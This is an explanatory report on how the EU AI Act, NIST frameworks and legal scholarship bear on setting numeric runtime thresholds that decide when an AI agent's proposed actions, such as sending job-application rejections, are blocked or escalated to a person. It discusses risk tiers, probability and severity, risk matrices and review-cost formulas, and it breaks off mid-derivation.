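# Turning legal risk categories into numeric runtime thresholds for AI agents

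## What the laws and frameworks require, and what a runtime threshold is

A runtime threshold is a numerical cutoff that software checks while an AI agent is working. When the agent proposes an action that scores above the cutoff, the software blocks the action, asks a person to approve it, or takes another step that its operator chose beforehand. Organisations can use these cutoffs to carry out legal duties. However, the European Union's AI Act, the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and most similar texts describe risk, oversight and acceptable harm in words, so someone has to choose the numbers.

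### Agents, tool calls and the parts of a threshold

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. The model itself only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool (such as an email account or a database) and gives the values to pass to it (such as a recipient and a message). Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then chooses its next step. The agent's execution path is the sequence of steps it has taken so far on one task. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five properties that separate agents from other AI systems: they plan, call external tools, carry out intermediate steps without approval for each one, change things in the outside world, and adjust the plan to the results. The paper describes tool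 calling as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

Between the request and the running of the tool there is a gap, and a policy engine works in that gap. This is the software that checks each proposed action against rules and decides whether the action goes ahead. A runtime threshold is one kind of rule for it, with three parts:

- a score, the number that software assigns to the agent or to the action it proposes;
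- a cutoff, the value with which the policy engine compares the score;
- a resulting action, which may be to block the tool call, to write a warning into a log, or to pause until a person approves or rejects the step (escalation).

A rule might hold an outgoing email for human review if its risk score is above 0.6. Someone has to choose how the score is calculated, where the cutoff is, and what happens above it. Raising the cutoff to 0.7 lets more emails through, and so does logging emails instead of holding them. The score can also depend on what the agent did before the action. An email written after the agent read someone's private social media page may deserve a higher score than an identical one written after it read a CV. A designer may therefore want to score the whole execution path, not just the last step.

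### An agent that rejects job applicants

An employer might buy an agent to handle the applications for an advertised job. For each application, the agent opens the file in the employer's applicant database, extracts the education and work history from the CV, compares them with the job requirements and gives the applicant a suitability score. It then ranks the applicants, books interviews with the strongest through the recruiters' calendar, and emails rejections to the weakest. Nannini and colleagues include much the same agent in their list of common types, except that theirs drafts the rejections rather than sending them.

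This example uses two scores that are easy to confuse. The agent uses the suitability score, which rates the applicant, to decide whom to reject. The policy engine uses the risk score, which rates the agent's proposed action, to decide whether the agent may send the rejection before a recruiter has looked at it. An applicant can have a very low suitability score while the rejection has a high risk score, for instance because the CV was a badly scanned image and the agent could read only half of it.

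### How the AI Act puts the agent in its high-risk tier

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, divides AI systems into risk tiers, legal categories that decide which duties apply. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page that summarises the law, distinguishes four levels. The highest level covers nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs for recruitment, are lawful but carry heavy duties. The third level covers systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots, whose users must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The remaining systems pose little or no risk, and the Act leaves them largely unregulated.

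A system can be high-risk under Article 6(1), which relies on product law, if it is a product such as a lift or a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It can also be high-risk under Article 6(2) if its use is listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, from biometrics to the administration of justice. Point 4(a) covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, which includes the job-screening agent.

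For a system on the list, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), "the only relevant determinant" is whether its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses. The provider, the party that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, settles that purpose through its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. (The Commission published the draft for consultation in May 2026. The guidelines do not bind anyone, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.)

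This test does not depend on how many applicants the agent rejects, how often it errs or how much harm an error does. An agent that wrongly rejects one applicant in ten thousand is in the same tier as one that wrongly rejects one in five. The legislators weighed risk once, for whole categories of use, when they drew up the list they enacted. "High-risk" therefore contains no number that a programmer could copy.

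Article 6(3) looks at first like an opening for measurement. Under it, a listed system leaves the tier if it "does not pose a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A provider might picture estimating that risk and comparing the estimate with a limit. The draft guidelines rule this out. A provider can claim the exemption only by showing that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

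- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter;
- it performs a task that merely prepares for an assessment.

A system that meets one of the four conditions may leave the high-risk tier even if some risk remains, and the European Commission adds that there is "no separate or independent assessment" of whether it poses a significant risk. The provider itself checks whether the system meets a condition and must document that check. However, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work or reliability.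 Scoring an applicant's suitability from a CV is clearly profiling, so the agent cannot use the exemption.

Some parts of the agent's work would not be high-risk if they stood alone. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples for this area, exempts a tool that only schedules interviews and one that only acknowledges applications, but it treats a tool for scoring applicants' answers as high-risk. Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot split an agent into such pieces and claim the exemption for each, because components whose joint output materially influences a decision about a person count as one system. The Commission explicitly applies this to "agentic AI systems" whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

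The risk tier applies to the agent as a whole and stays the same at every step of the execution path. For example, sending an interview reminder and sending a rejection are both actions of a high-risk system. A policy engine has to distinguish between them, and it can't use the tier to do so because both actions share it.

A provider also cannot lower the tier by adding human review. Human involvement doesn't change whether a use is on the list of high-risk uses. It can matter only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving work a person has already finished. An employer that sends every rejection to a recruiter for approval still has a high-risk system. Escalation is a way of meeting the duties that come with the tier.

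Many agents are general office assistants whose providers did not have recruitment in mind. Under the draft guidelines, the intended purpose of such an agent depends on how the provider presents it. If the terms of service, advertising and documentation describe an assistant for all kinds of work and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A provider cannot rely on a ban on recruitment in its terms of service if its advertisements show the assistant sorting CVs.

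There is no legal category for agents. Nannini and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the draft technical standards give the word "agent" a normative role. They read this as a deliberate choice to regulate by function, and they argue that agents meet every element of the Act's broad definition of an AI system. Their paper appeared in April 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act and introduced the phrase "Agentic AI". The phrase appears in a list of codes that describe which technologies an outside assessment body is competent to examine, under the code for "other emerging AI technologies". The code creates no tier or duty for agents as such.

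### What the high-risk duties look like in words

Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm ...". Probability is a number between 0 and 1, but the article provides no scale for severity and no rule for combining the two, so the definition alone can't produce a numeric risk score. People disagree about whether legal harms such as discrimination can be placed on a scale at all.

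Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process. Under paragraph 5, the provider must adopt measures such that the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The requirement does not specify who judges the risk or by what standard. In practice, a recruitment agent's provider judges it first, because for Annex III systems the Act involves outside assessment bodies only for biometrics.

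Paragraph 8 of the same article requires providers to test their systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. The AI Act therefore requires the provider to choose thresholds, but these differ from a runtime cutoff. For example, a provider might decide that the agent must wrongly reject no more than 2% of qualified applicants in a test set before it goes on sale. That figure describes the agent's average behaviour in a trial, so it does not determine whether a particular rejection should wait for a recruiter.

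Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use, with oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. A threshold that pauses a rejection and shows it to a recruiter is one natural way to build this, but the article doesn't specify which rejections should pause, or what share of them. Paragraph 5 does set a minimum number of reviewers for certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two people must separately confirm every match before anyone acts on it, whatever the system's confidence score.

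Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" but sets no number for that level. The provider chooses the accuracy metrics and must declare them, along with the level of accuracy, in the instructions for use, so customers will be able to read a figure for every such system.

The amendments of July 2026 did not change any of this wording. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the amending regulation, contains no changes to Articles 7 to 9 or 12 to 16. A new Article 2(13) lets the Commission limit some of these duties for products that other EU safety law already covers, but this does not concern recruitment.

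One of the amendments, which the European Union wrote in mid-2026, deals directly with controls that work while a system is running, but it too gives no numeric threshold. It bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent. For systems not made for that purpose, the ban depends on whether such images are a foreseeable result and whether the provider has reasonable safeguards against them. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the regulation, give "runtime prompt guardrails" as an example of a safeguard. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden output.

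### A number the law does contain

Unlike the "high-risk" category, the rule for general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models on which most agents run, has a quantity that a developer can calculate, a cutoff, and a consequence. Article 51 presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. A model with high-impact capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider takes on additional duties. Exceeding the cutoff creates only a presumption, so the provider may argue that its model should not be classified this way. The Commission may also designate a model that falls below the cutoff, or change the cutoff itself.

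The legislators got a usable number by choosing computation, which is easy to count, as a proxy for the danger of a very capable model, which is hard to measure. That number is no use as a runtime threshold for the job-screening agent. It describes the training of the underlying model, which ended before the agent screened any CVs, and it is the same for every action the agent takes. Nannini and colleagues stress that when an agent is built on another company's model, the model and the system are regulated separately, each with its own duties. The agent would be high-risk whether its model was trained with 10²⁴ operations or 10²⁶.

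The EU texts contain many other figures, some of which set sanctions. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office may impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. Other figures appear in examples. On its page about employment, the European Commission describes a tutoring platform whose software gives each tutor a performance score and suspends the tutor's account for a month if the score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks running. This is a complete runtime threshold, with a score, a cutoff and a resulting action. The Commission presents the system as an example of high risk because the cutoff can end somebody's work. The score of 4 and the three-week period are not legal standards, so another platform could not rely on them to comply with the law.

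### When the duties apply, and the standards that were meant to come first

The duties in Articles 9, 14 and 15 do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, the date usually given in sources from before mid-2026. An amending regulation, dated 8 July 2026 and in force since 27 July, set new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the job-screening agent, and 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under product law. Systems of a type and model already on the market before the new date come under the duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If a high-risk system is meant for public authorities, however, its providers and deployers (the parties that use it under their own authority) must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Other parts of the Act already apply, including the original prohibitions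 (since February 2025), the rules for general-purpose models (since August 2025) and the ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images (since 2 December 2026).

The main reason for the delay is that the harmonised standards are late. EU product law normally leaves technical detail to these standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write at the Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. If any official text turns "acceptable" or "appropriate" into something a programmer could implement, it will most likely be one of these standards. The Commission requested them in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one harmonised standard has appeared, in October 2026. It covers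 quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work. The rest were still in development when the timeline was last updated.

The unfinished standards include the three that matter most for thresholds. The draft prEN 18228 covers risk management under Article 9, prEN 18229-1 covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18229-2 covers accuracy and robustness. Nannini and colleagues worked from the January 2026 drafts, but confidentiality rules kept them from citing clauses, and they describe only the scope. They report that the risk management standard will require a provider to consider how autonomous and adaptive the system is when identifying risks, but the requirement as they describe it sets no numeric value. The finished standards might still contain test methods or even minimum levels, so it is not yet known whether they will set values or leave them to the provider.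 Nannini and colleagues also cite a forecast by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts over time in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, a threshold tuned on last year's behaviour would not make the agent compliant once it has changed in this way. They advise providers to begin with an inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For the job-screening agent, the inventory would list the rejection email and the calendar booking separately, which the risk tier does not do.

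### Frameworks outside EU law

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It groups the work under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation decides to accept. Instead, NIST expects each organisation to determine and document its own tolerance, which later steps refer back to. Before deployment, for example, the organisation should show that the residual risk does not exceed its tolerance. The tolerance therefore serves as a threshold whose value the organisation sets. Article 9(5) of the AI Act also gives no figure, and it is less explicit about who should set one.

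The Generative AI Profile (2024), a companion document for systems that generate text, images or code, goes a little further. It suggests setting minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and reviewing them as part of a go/no-go decision on deployment. NIST again leaves the values to the organisation, and the decision happens before the system is running. NIST began its 2026 work on agents by requesting information in January on how to secure them and starting an initiative in February to develop standards for them. Neither step set a value for a runtime cutoff.

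Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, applied the NIST approach to agents in their Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile (2026). Because the profile works within NIST's four functions, an organisation that adopts it still has to set its own risk tolerance before it can decide when an agent should stop.

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026), issued in January by the Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to limit what an agent can reach and to define checkpoints where a person must approve the next step, especially for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Each organisation chooses its own checkpoints. Because these are categories of action, a policy engine can enforce them without a score. For example, a hiring agent could book interviews freely but need a recruiter's approval for every rejection, since an email can't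 be unsent. That may be enough for an employer with forty applicants, but one with forty thousand will want to send most rejections without review and hold only the doubtful ones, and it will need its own score and cutoff to identify them.

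## Whether legal risk can be expressed as a number

An employer that has to write its own risk score can start from the AI Act, which defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Commission has never published a method for calculating risk under this definition. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show that probability, severity and their combination each have several defensible readings, so the same system can fall above or below a threshold depending on which reading is used. They still conclude that measuring risk is compatible with fundamental rights, as long as companies don't choose the method themselves.

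### What the probability refers to

Anyone who states a probability has to say what event it refers to. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a forecast with a 40% chance of rain. It could mean that rain fell on about 40% of similar days in the past. It could also mean that rain will fall for about 40% of the day or over about 40% of the region, and in either of those cases some rain is almost certain.

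With an AI system, the event might be that one interaction causes harm, or that at least one interaction does so in the course of a year. Suppose the job-screening agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone each time it decides on an application, and that the decisions are independent. The chance that a single decision does no harm is 0.9999, so the chance of at least one harm in n decisions is

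1 − 0.9999ⁿ

If an agent has a 0.01% chance of causing harm in each decision, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one harm in 10,000 decisions is about 63%. With one decision per applicant, the chance is 0.4% for an employer with 40 applicants and 98% for an employer with 40,000. A provider could truthfully describe the same agent's risk of harm as 0.01% or 63%, depending on whether it counts one decision or 10,000.

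The independence assumption matters too. An agent that misreads one CV layout will probably misread it every time, so its errors come in clusters. In the extreme case, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault that harms all 10,000 applicants, and otherwise nobody is harmed. The chance that anyone is harmed is then only 0.01%, but the average number of harmed applicants is still one, the same as if the errors were independent.

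Runtime thresholds can miss accumulated risk because a policy engine usually scores one action at a time. If it holds back rejections with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, it will never hold back the rejections in the example above, which each have a 1 in 10,000 chance, however many the agent sends. Gasiola and colleagues make a similar point about social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly while the total effect is large.

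Even when everyone agrees on the event, its probability can be hard to measure. Testing costs money, harm may appear long after the decision, and some harms are so rare that nobody has observed one. The estimate then depends on a statistical convention. Say a recruiter rechecks 100 rejections and finds no mistakes, so the observed error rate is zero. A Bayesian analyst who starts by assuming that all error rates are equally likely, then updates that assumption with the data, gets about 1%. A cautious analyst might report the upper 95% confidence limit, which is about 3%. All three calculations are correct, but only the first two results would fall below a 2% cutoff. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations because they think no single interpretation suits every case.

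### Severity when a right has no price

Money is the usual unit for comparing different kinds of harm, and it works fairly well for some rights. If an applicant has a one in twenty chance of getting a job that pays €5,000 a year more than their current one, a wrongful rejection costs them €250 on average in the first year. The financial loss is the same if the agent rejected them because of their ethnic origin, but it doesn't include the harm of the discrimination itself.

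Gasiola and colleagues give several reasons why legal risk is hard to quantify. Harm to privacy may leave no visible evidence, since it can be a loss of control or a fear of future misuse. Severity also depends on whose view counts. A house, for example, may be worth more to its owner than to the market, and courts sometimes take such perceptions into account. In its impact assessment for the Act, the Commission concluded that it could not quantify the effect on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

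Courts assign a monetary value to some violations. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded €400 to a man whose personal data the Commission had unlawfully transferred to a third country. But a damages award determines what one person receives after a violation, so €400 would be a poor measure of the severity of every unlawful transfer.

Gasiola and colleagues instead favour an ordinal scale, which ranks harms without measuring how far apart they are. When a court decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case, it ranks one interest above another, and many such decisions together could reveal an order. The Act also relies on comparison. Before the Commission adds a use to the high-risk list, Article 7 requires it to find that the use poses a risk equivalent to or greater than that of uses already listed.

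A ranking is enough for some runtime rules. If a wrongful rejection is worse than a badly timed interview, the employer can hold rejections for a recruiter and let interview bookings go through without review. But a ranking doesn't show how many badly timed interviews are as bad as one wrongful rejection, which an employer with limited reviewing time may need to know.

### Expected risk and the severity-first reading

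The most familiar way to combine probability and severity is expected risk. Multiply the probability of each harmful event by its severity, then add up the products:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a possible event, P(E) is its probability and s(E) is its severity. If an event of severity 1,000 has a 30% chance of happening and the only other outcome is harmless, the expected risk is 300. A regulator could then treat a system as high-risk whenever its expected risk exceeds a cutoff.

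The problem with expected risk is that a low enough probability offsets any severity. Suppose the job-screening agent makes a discriminatory rejection, with a severity of 1,000, once in every 100,000 applications. It also double-books an interview, with a severity of 1, once in every 20. The expected risk per application is 0.01 for discrimination and 0.05 for double booking, so a policy engine that ranked actions by expected risk would have the recruiter check for double bookings before discriminatory rejections.

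In what Gasiola and colleagues call a severity-first approach, the regulator sets a cutoff for severity and considers probability only for the cases above it. The regulator would therefore exclude double booking, however often it happens, but keep discriminatory rejection and consider its rarity only afterwards. Reversing the order would produce a different set of high-risk systems, because the regulator would exclude rare but grave harms before assessing their severity.

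Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implicitly follows the severity-first order. Their best evidence is Article 5, which lists prohibited practices. With certain exceptions, it bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, however unlikely a given system is to harm anyone. A pure expected-risk test would have allowed such systems whenever the probability of harm was low enough. Other bans in Article 5, such as the one on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, do mention likelihood, which Gasiola and colleagues interpret as a secondary check after severity.

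Severity and probability still don't explain the whole article. Employers may use emotion recognition on their workers only for medical or safety reasons, although the intrusion is much the same whatever the reason. Gasiola and colleagues therefore add a balancing analysis with four elements: the expected risk without regulation, the benefit of the system's purpose, the reduction in risk from regulation, and the cost of that regulation to companies and authorities. The right tier is the lowest one that leaves an acceptable balance. This describes how a legislator might reason, but the four elements have no common unit, so a programmer could not calculate a tier from them.

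Article 6(3) fits the severity-first reading less well. Gasiola and colleagues treat it as the second step, where a listed system can leave the high-risk tier if it has a low probability of interfering with rights. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, however, a system qualifies for the exemption only on the basis of the kind of task it performs, so a provider could not claim it by measuring a one in a million chance of harm. If the Court of Justice agrees with the draft, measured probability will play no part in deciding whether a listed use is high-risk, and the classification will depend on the legislators' view of the use's severity.

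### Risk hacking

Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever definition or measurement yields the lower risk, and therefore a lower tier or lighter duties. In one of their examples, a company equates probability with observed frequency, which gives it a reason to collect little data. If it doesn't look for harm, it observes none and estimates the probability as zero. Multiplying probability by severity then gives a risk of zero, however severe the harm could be.

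A regulator could reverse this incentive by requiring the upper confidence limit instead. A company that rechecked ten rejections and found no errors would have to report a possible error rate of 26%. If it rechecked 1,000 and found none, it could report 0.3%. The company would then benefit from collecting more data, although it would still decide what counts as an error.

A company can also change the estimated risk by choosing which event to measure. The EU AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers systems that cause significant harm or are "reasonably likely" to do so. A provider that calculates the likelihood of harm in a single conversation may conclude that its chatbot is lawful, while an authority that calculates it across a year's conversations may conclude that the Act prohibits the chatbot.

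The job-screening agent's provider has less scope to lower the agent's classification by adjusting a probability, because the agent's profiling rules out the exemption. If a system doesn't profile people, a provider who wants the lower tier would probably do better to describe the task as merely preparatory than to adjust a probability. According to the European Commission, market surveillance authorities supervise the provider's assessment. Providers have more scope under Article 9, where they judge the residual risk of their own systems. An employer that sets its own runtime scores has similar freedom.

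So far this argument rests on incentives. Gasiola and colleagues document no case of risk hacking under the Act, whose high-risk duties do not yet apply. The observed cases of gaming come from older numeric rules in other fields.

### The objection that rights are not quantities

Some legal scholars object to measuring risks to rights at all. *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights* (Malgieri and Santos, 2025) describes a rights-based tradition that treats fundamental rights as moral boundaries protecting human dignity. In this tradition, a company either respects a right or violates it, and a violation need not cause measurable damage. Harm scores that cover only money and health leave out much of what the rights protect, including privacy and freedom of expression.

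Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, whose work Malgieri and Santos discuss, belong to this tradition but still give "risk to a right" a meaning. For them, the risk is the legal uncertainty that can arise over whether a new technology's effect on people violates a right. The closer a practice comes to a clear violation, the more precaution it calls for.

Legal questions that depend on judgment are a serious difficulty for numeric scores. Suppose a hiring agent marks applicants down for gaps in their employment, and this affects more women than men. An auditor can count how often it happens, but whether it is unlawful discrimination depends partly on whether the employer can justify the practice, and checking another 10,000 rejections won't settle that. A lawyer could estimate a 30% chance that a court would find a violation, but that number is the lawyer's confidence in a legal argument. It can't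 be calibrated against the outcomes of thousands of similar cases, as an error rate can.

Malgieri and Santos reject scores based only on harm, but they also think the yes-or-no approach is too crude for laws that require companies to assess severity. They propose measuring interferences, meaning any effect on a right, from trivial contact to outright violation. Staring at someone in a crowd interferes slightly with their private life. Filming them there is more serious, filming them in their living room is more serious still, and filming them in the toilet is among the most serious interferences of this kind. The EU's Court of Justice also speaks of measuring how serious an interference is when it decides whether a restriction is proportionate.

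Malgieri and Santos propose three groups of parameters. The first is objective and includes how long an infringement lasts, whether it can be reversed and how many people it could affect. The second covers how severe the infringement seems to the individual, the affected group and society, and the third covers its practical consequences for people's lives. An assessor rates each parameter as low, medium or high. Like Gasiola and colleagues, Malgieri and Santos assess severity before likelihood, because an assessor has to know what the interference is before estimating how often it will happen.

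However, their method is hard to automate. They warn that severity is not a simple mathematical calculation and that any number assigned to it must rest on a person's assessment of all the relevant circumstances. An employer could ask a lawyer to rate whole classes of action in advance and load the ratings into the policy engine, but the engine would apply those ratings to applicants whose circumstances the lawyer never saw.

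Another problem is that cutoffs usually treat everything below them as negligible. Malgieri and Santos note that the Court of Justice has refused to set a minimum level of seriousness for non-material damage under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Even a person's fear that someone will misuse their data can count as such damage. An employer may have good reasons not to review a rejection that scores 0.2, but the applicant may still have a claim.

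### Whether ordered scales are enough

Gasiola and colleagues respond to the objection by arguing that severity only has to be ranked, not priced. Assessors can judge one interference worse than another and sort interferences into coarse levels such as low, medium, high and very high. Other researchers have built tools on similar lines. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* introduces one, the FRIAct, which turns qualitative ratings of effects on rights into a quantitative output.

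The difficulty begins when someone combines an ordered severity scale with a probability scale, usually in a risk matrix. This is a grid with probability on one axis, severity on the other, and a priority such as "high" or "medium" in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analyzed these grids mathematically and found that they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

A risk matrix can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. In the simplest grid, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a cut between low and high at 0.5. An action that scores 0.51 on both scales is high on both, so it gets top priority. An action with a probability of 0.49 and a severity of 1.0 is high on only one, so it gets medium priority. But if risk is measured as probability times severity, the first action's risk is about 0.26, roughly half the second's 0.49.

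Moving the cuts between cells doesn't fix this. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the proof geometrically. Points with an equal product of probability and severity lie on a downward-sloping curve, but the cells have horizontal and vertical edges. Some cells must therefore contain both larger and smaller risks than their neighbours. Adding cells makes the errors smaller but does not remove them.

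Cox also asked which grids avoid the worst errors, and set three modest conditions. Every risk in a red (top-priority) cell must exceed every risk in a green (bottom-priority) cell, a small increase must not take a risk straight from green to red, and equal risks should have the same colour as far as the grid allows. Only one colouring of a three-by-three grid with three colours meets these conditions. The top right cell is red, the lowest-probability row and the lowest-severity column are green, and the other cells are yellow.

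In Cox's consistent grid, a harm of the greatest severity is green whenever its probability falls in the lowest band. Under the severity-first reading of Article 5 of the AI Act, such a harm can't be green even at the lowest probability. A matrix that follows this reading would therefore break Cox's conditions. But those conditions assume that true risk is the product of probability and severity, so if the Act doesn't define risk that way, breaking them is not necessarily a mistake.

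Cox's other findings apply whether or not the product is the right measure. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because many different hazards share a cell. Two people can also give the same hazard opposite ratings, since deciding what counts as "severe" takes judgement. A matrix can also be worse than chance at ranking risks by expected harm if severe harms are usually rare and minor ones common, as with the discriminatory rejection and the double booking.

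Ordered scales also cause trouble when software treats their labels as quantities. Suppose an outgoing email has probability level 3 and severity level 1, and a rejection has probability level 1 and severity level 2. Multiplying gives 3 for the email and 2 for the rejection. If the designer instead numbers the severity levels 1, 4 and 16, which preserves their order, the email still scores 3 but the rejection scores 4, so the ranking reverses without any new information about either action.

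Glen Alleman defended matrices in the comments below the blog post, where he described using them for crewed spaceflight. He objected that probability and impact are really distributions, so multiplying two single numbers is wrong. The spaceflight programme defined each of its five levels in specific engineering terms. An employer could similarly define "severe" as a rejection that nobody can reverse before the job is filled. Recruiters would then disagree less about the ratings, but someone would still have to decide that irreversibility matters more than, for example, the number of people affected.

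Ordered scales are enough for a rule like "hold every action in the top severity class", but not for a risk score with a cutoff at 0.6, because such a score depends on the distances between levels, which nobody has measured.

### Reasonable measures and residual risk

The Act may not require such a precise score. A provider has to reduce risk and then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable, an approach that Oxford Law Blogs (2025) called "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". A common product safety test is whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under this test, a company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth.

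In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), Teichmann sorts the Act's tiers by how tolerable their risks are. Prohibited practices carry risks that no safeguard could make tolerable. High-risk systems are tolerable only if the provider has reduced their risks as far as reasonably practicable, and the lowest tier is broadly acceptable without further measures. Teichmann expects a provider to explain why the remaining risk is minor, or why safeguards and benefits outweigh it, rather than express it as a number.

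Suppose a recruiter's check of one of the job-screening agent's rejections costs €3. If one check in a hundred prevents a wrongful rejection, each prevented error costs €300. If the agent's other rejections are safer and only one check in a thousand finds an error, the cost rises to €3,000. The employer could place its cutoff where the cost becomes grossly disproportionate, and there are formulas for finding that point. But deciding what is disproportionate requires comparing euros with the severity of a wrongful rejection, which again raises the problem of the missing unit. Some harms are also excluded from this trade-off. Teichmann expects systematic discrimination to be unacceptable as a residual risk because it conflicts with the right to non-discrimination.

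Teichmann suggests that "a lower-impact high-risk AI", such as a CV-screening tool, might need only periodic audits and a way to override it, while a system that triages emergency patients might need a person who can intervene in real time. If so, an employer might not need to hold individual rejections for review. The Act requires oversight to match the risks but doesn't rank recruitment below other high-risk uses, so an employer would be unwise to rely on this suggestion alone.

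The comparison with ALARP is also open to dispute. Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, and it doesn't mention cost. In 2010 the Commission objected when a standard for medical devices treated a similar phrase, "as far as possible", as equivalent to ALARP. But the Act also describes many of its measures as "appropriate" and relies on proportionality, which is hard to apply without considering burdens. No court has yet decided how much weight cost may have.

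Whichever reading prevails, the right number will change over time. Providers must take account of the state of the art, meaning the methods available to competent developers. Teichmann infers that the acceptable residual risk shrinks as those methods improve. For example, a 2% error rate may be defensible while no agent can read scanned CVs reliably, but no longer defensible a year later when most can. A provider would therefore have to review its threshold even if its own agent had not changed.

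### Rules and standards

Legal theorists have long debated when a law should contain a number. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow, an American legal scholar, argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that they differ mainly in timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so a rule is worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often.

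By this reasoning, an agent that sends thousands of similar rejections is a good candidate for a rule. "Judged to be acceptable" is a standard, and somebody has to turn it into a rule before the agent starts work, because a policy engine can't wait for a court to interpret it. But a private cutoff doesn't replace the standard, so a court may still find the risk unacceptable even if the employer followed its own cutoff perfectly.

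Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett predicted in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017) that technology would make it unnecessary to choose between rules and standards. Lawmakers would state a general objective, and software would turn it into a specific instruction for each situation, which Casey and Niblett called a microdirective. For example, a driver might receive a speed limit calculated for the current weather and traffic. A policy engine works much like this when it decides whether an agent may send a particular rejection at that moment.

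Speed limits are an easy case, though, because lawmakers could state the objective as a balance of accidents and travel time, both of which can be measured. The AI Act's objective includes fundamental rights, and the Act doesn't specify how to weigh them against anything else. Casey and Niblett also describe lawmakers setting the objective, whereas Article 9 leaves much of that choice to the provider. According to StandICT.eu, defining acceptable residual risk is a key task in managing AI risks, and the planned European risk management standard will cover risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. If that standard leaves the level of acceptable risk to the provider, the provider will choose both the limit and how to measure whether its agent stays below it.

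## How a threshold can be calculated

An employer that has to set its own cutoff can derive one from the costs of harm and review, from a budget for expected violations, or from past cases that people have labelled. A regulator could also fix a maximum failure rate and require a test of whether the agent stays below it. Each method needs at least one number that neither the AI Act nor NIST's framework provides.

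### Comparing the cost of a review with the cost of harm

Let p be the probability that a proposed action is a violation, h the harm a violation causes, c the cost of one review, and d the share of violations that reviewers catch. Without a review, the expected harm is p × h. A review costs c and removes a share d of that harm, so it is worth its cost if p × h × d is greater than c. The policy engine should therefore escalate when

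p > c / (h × d)

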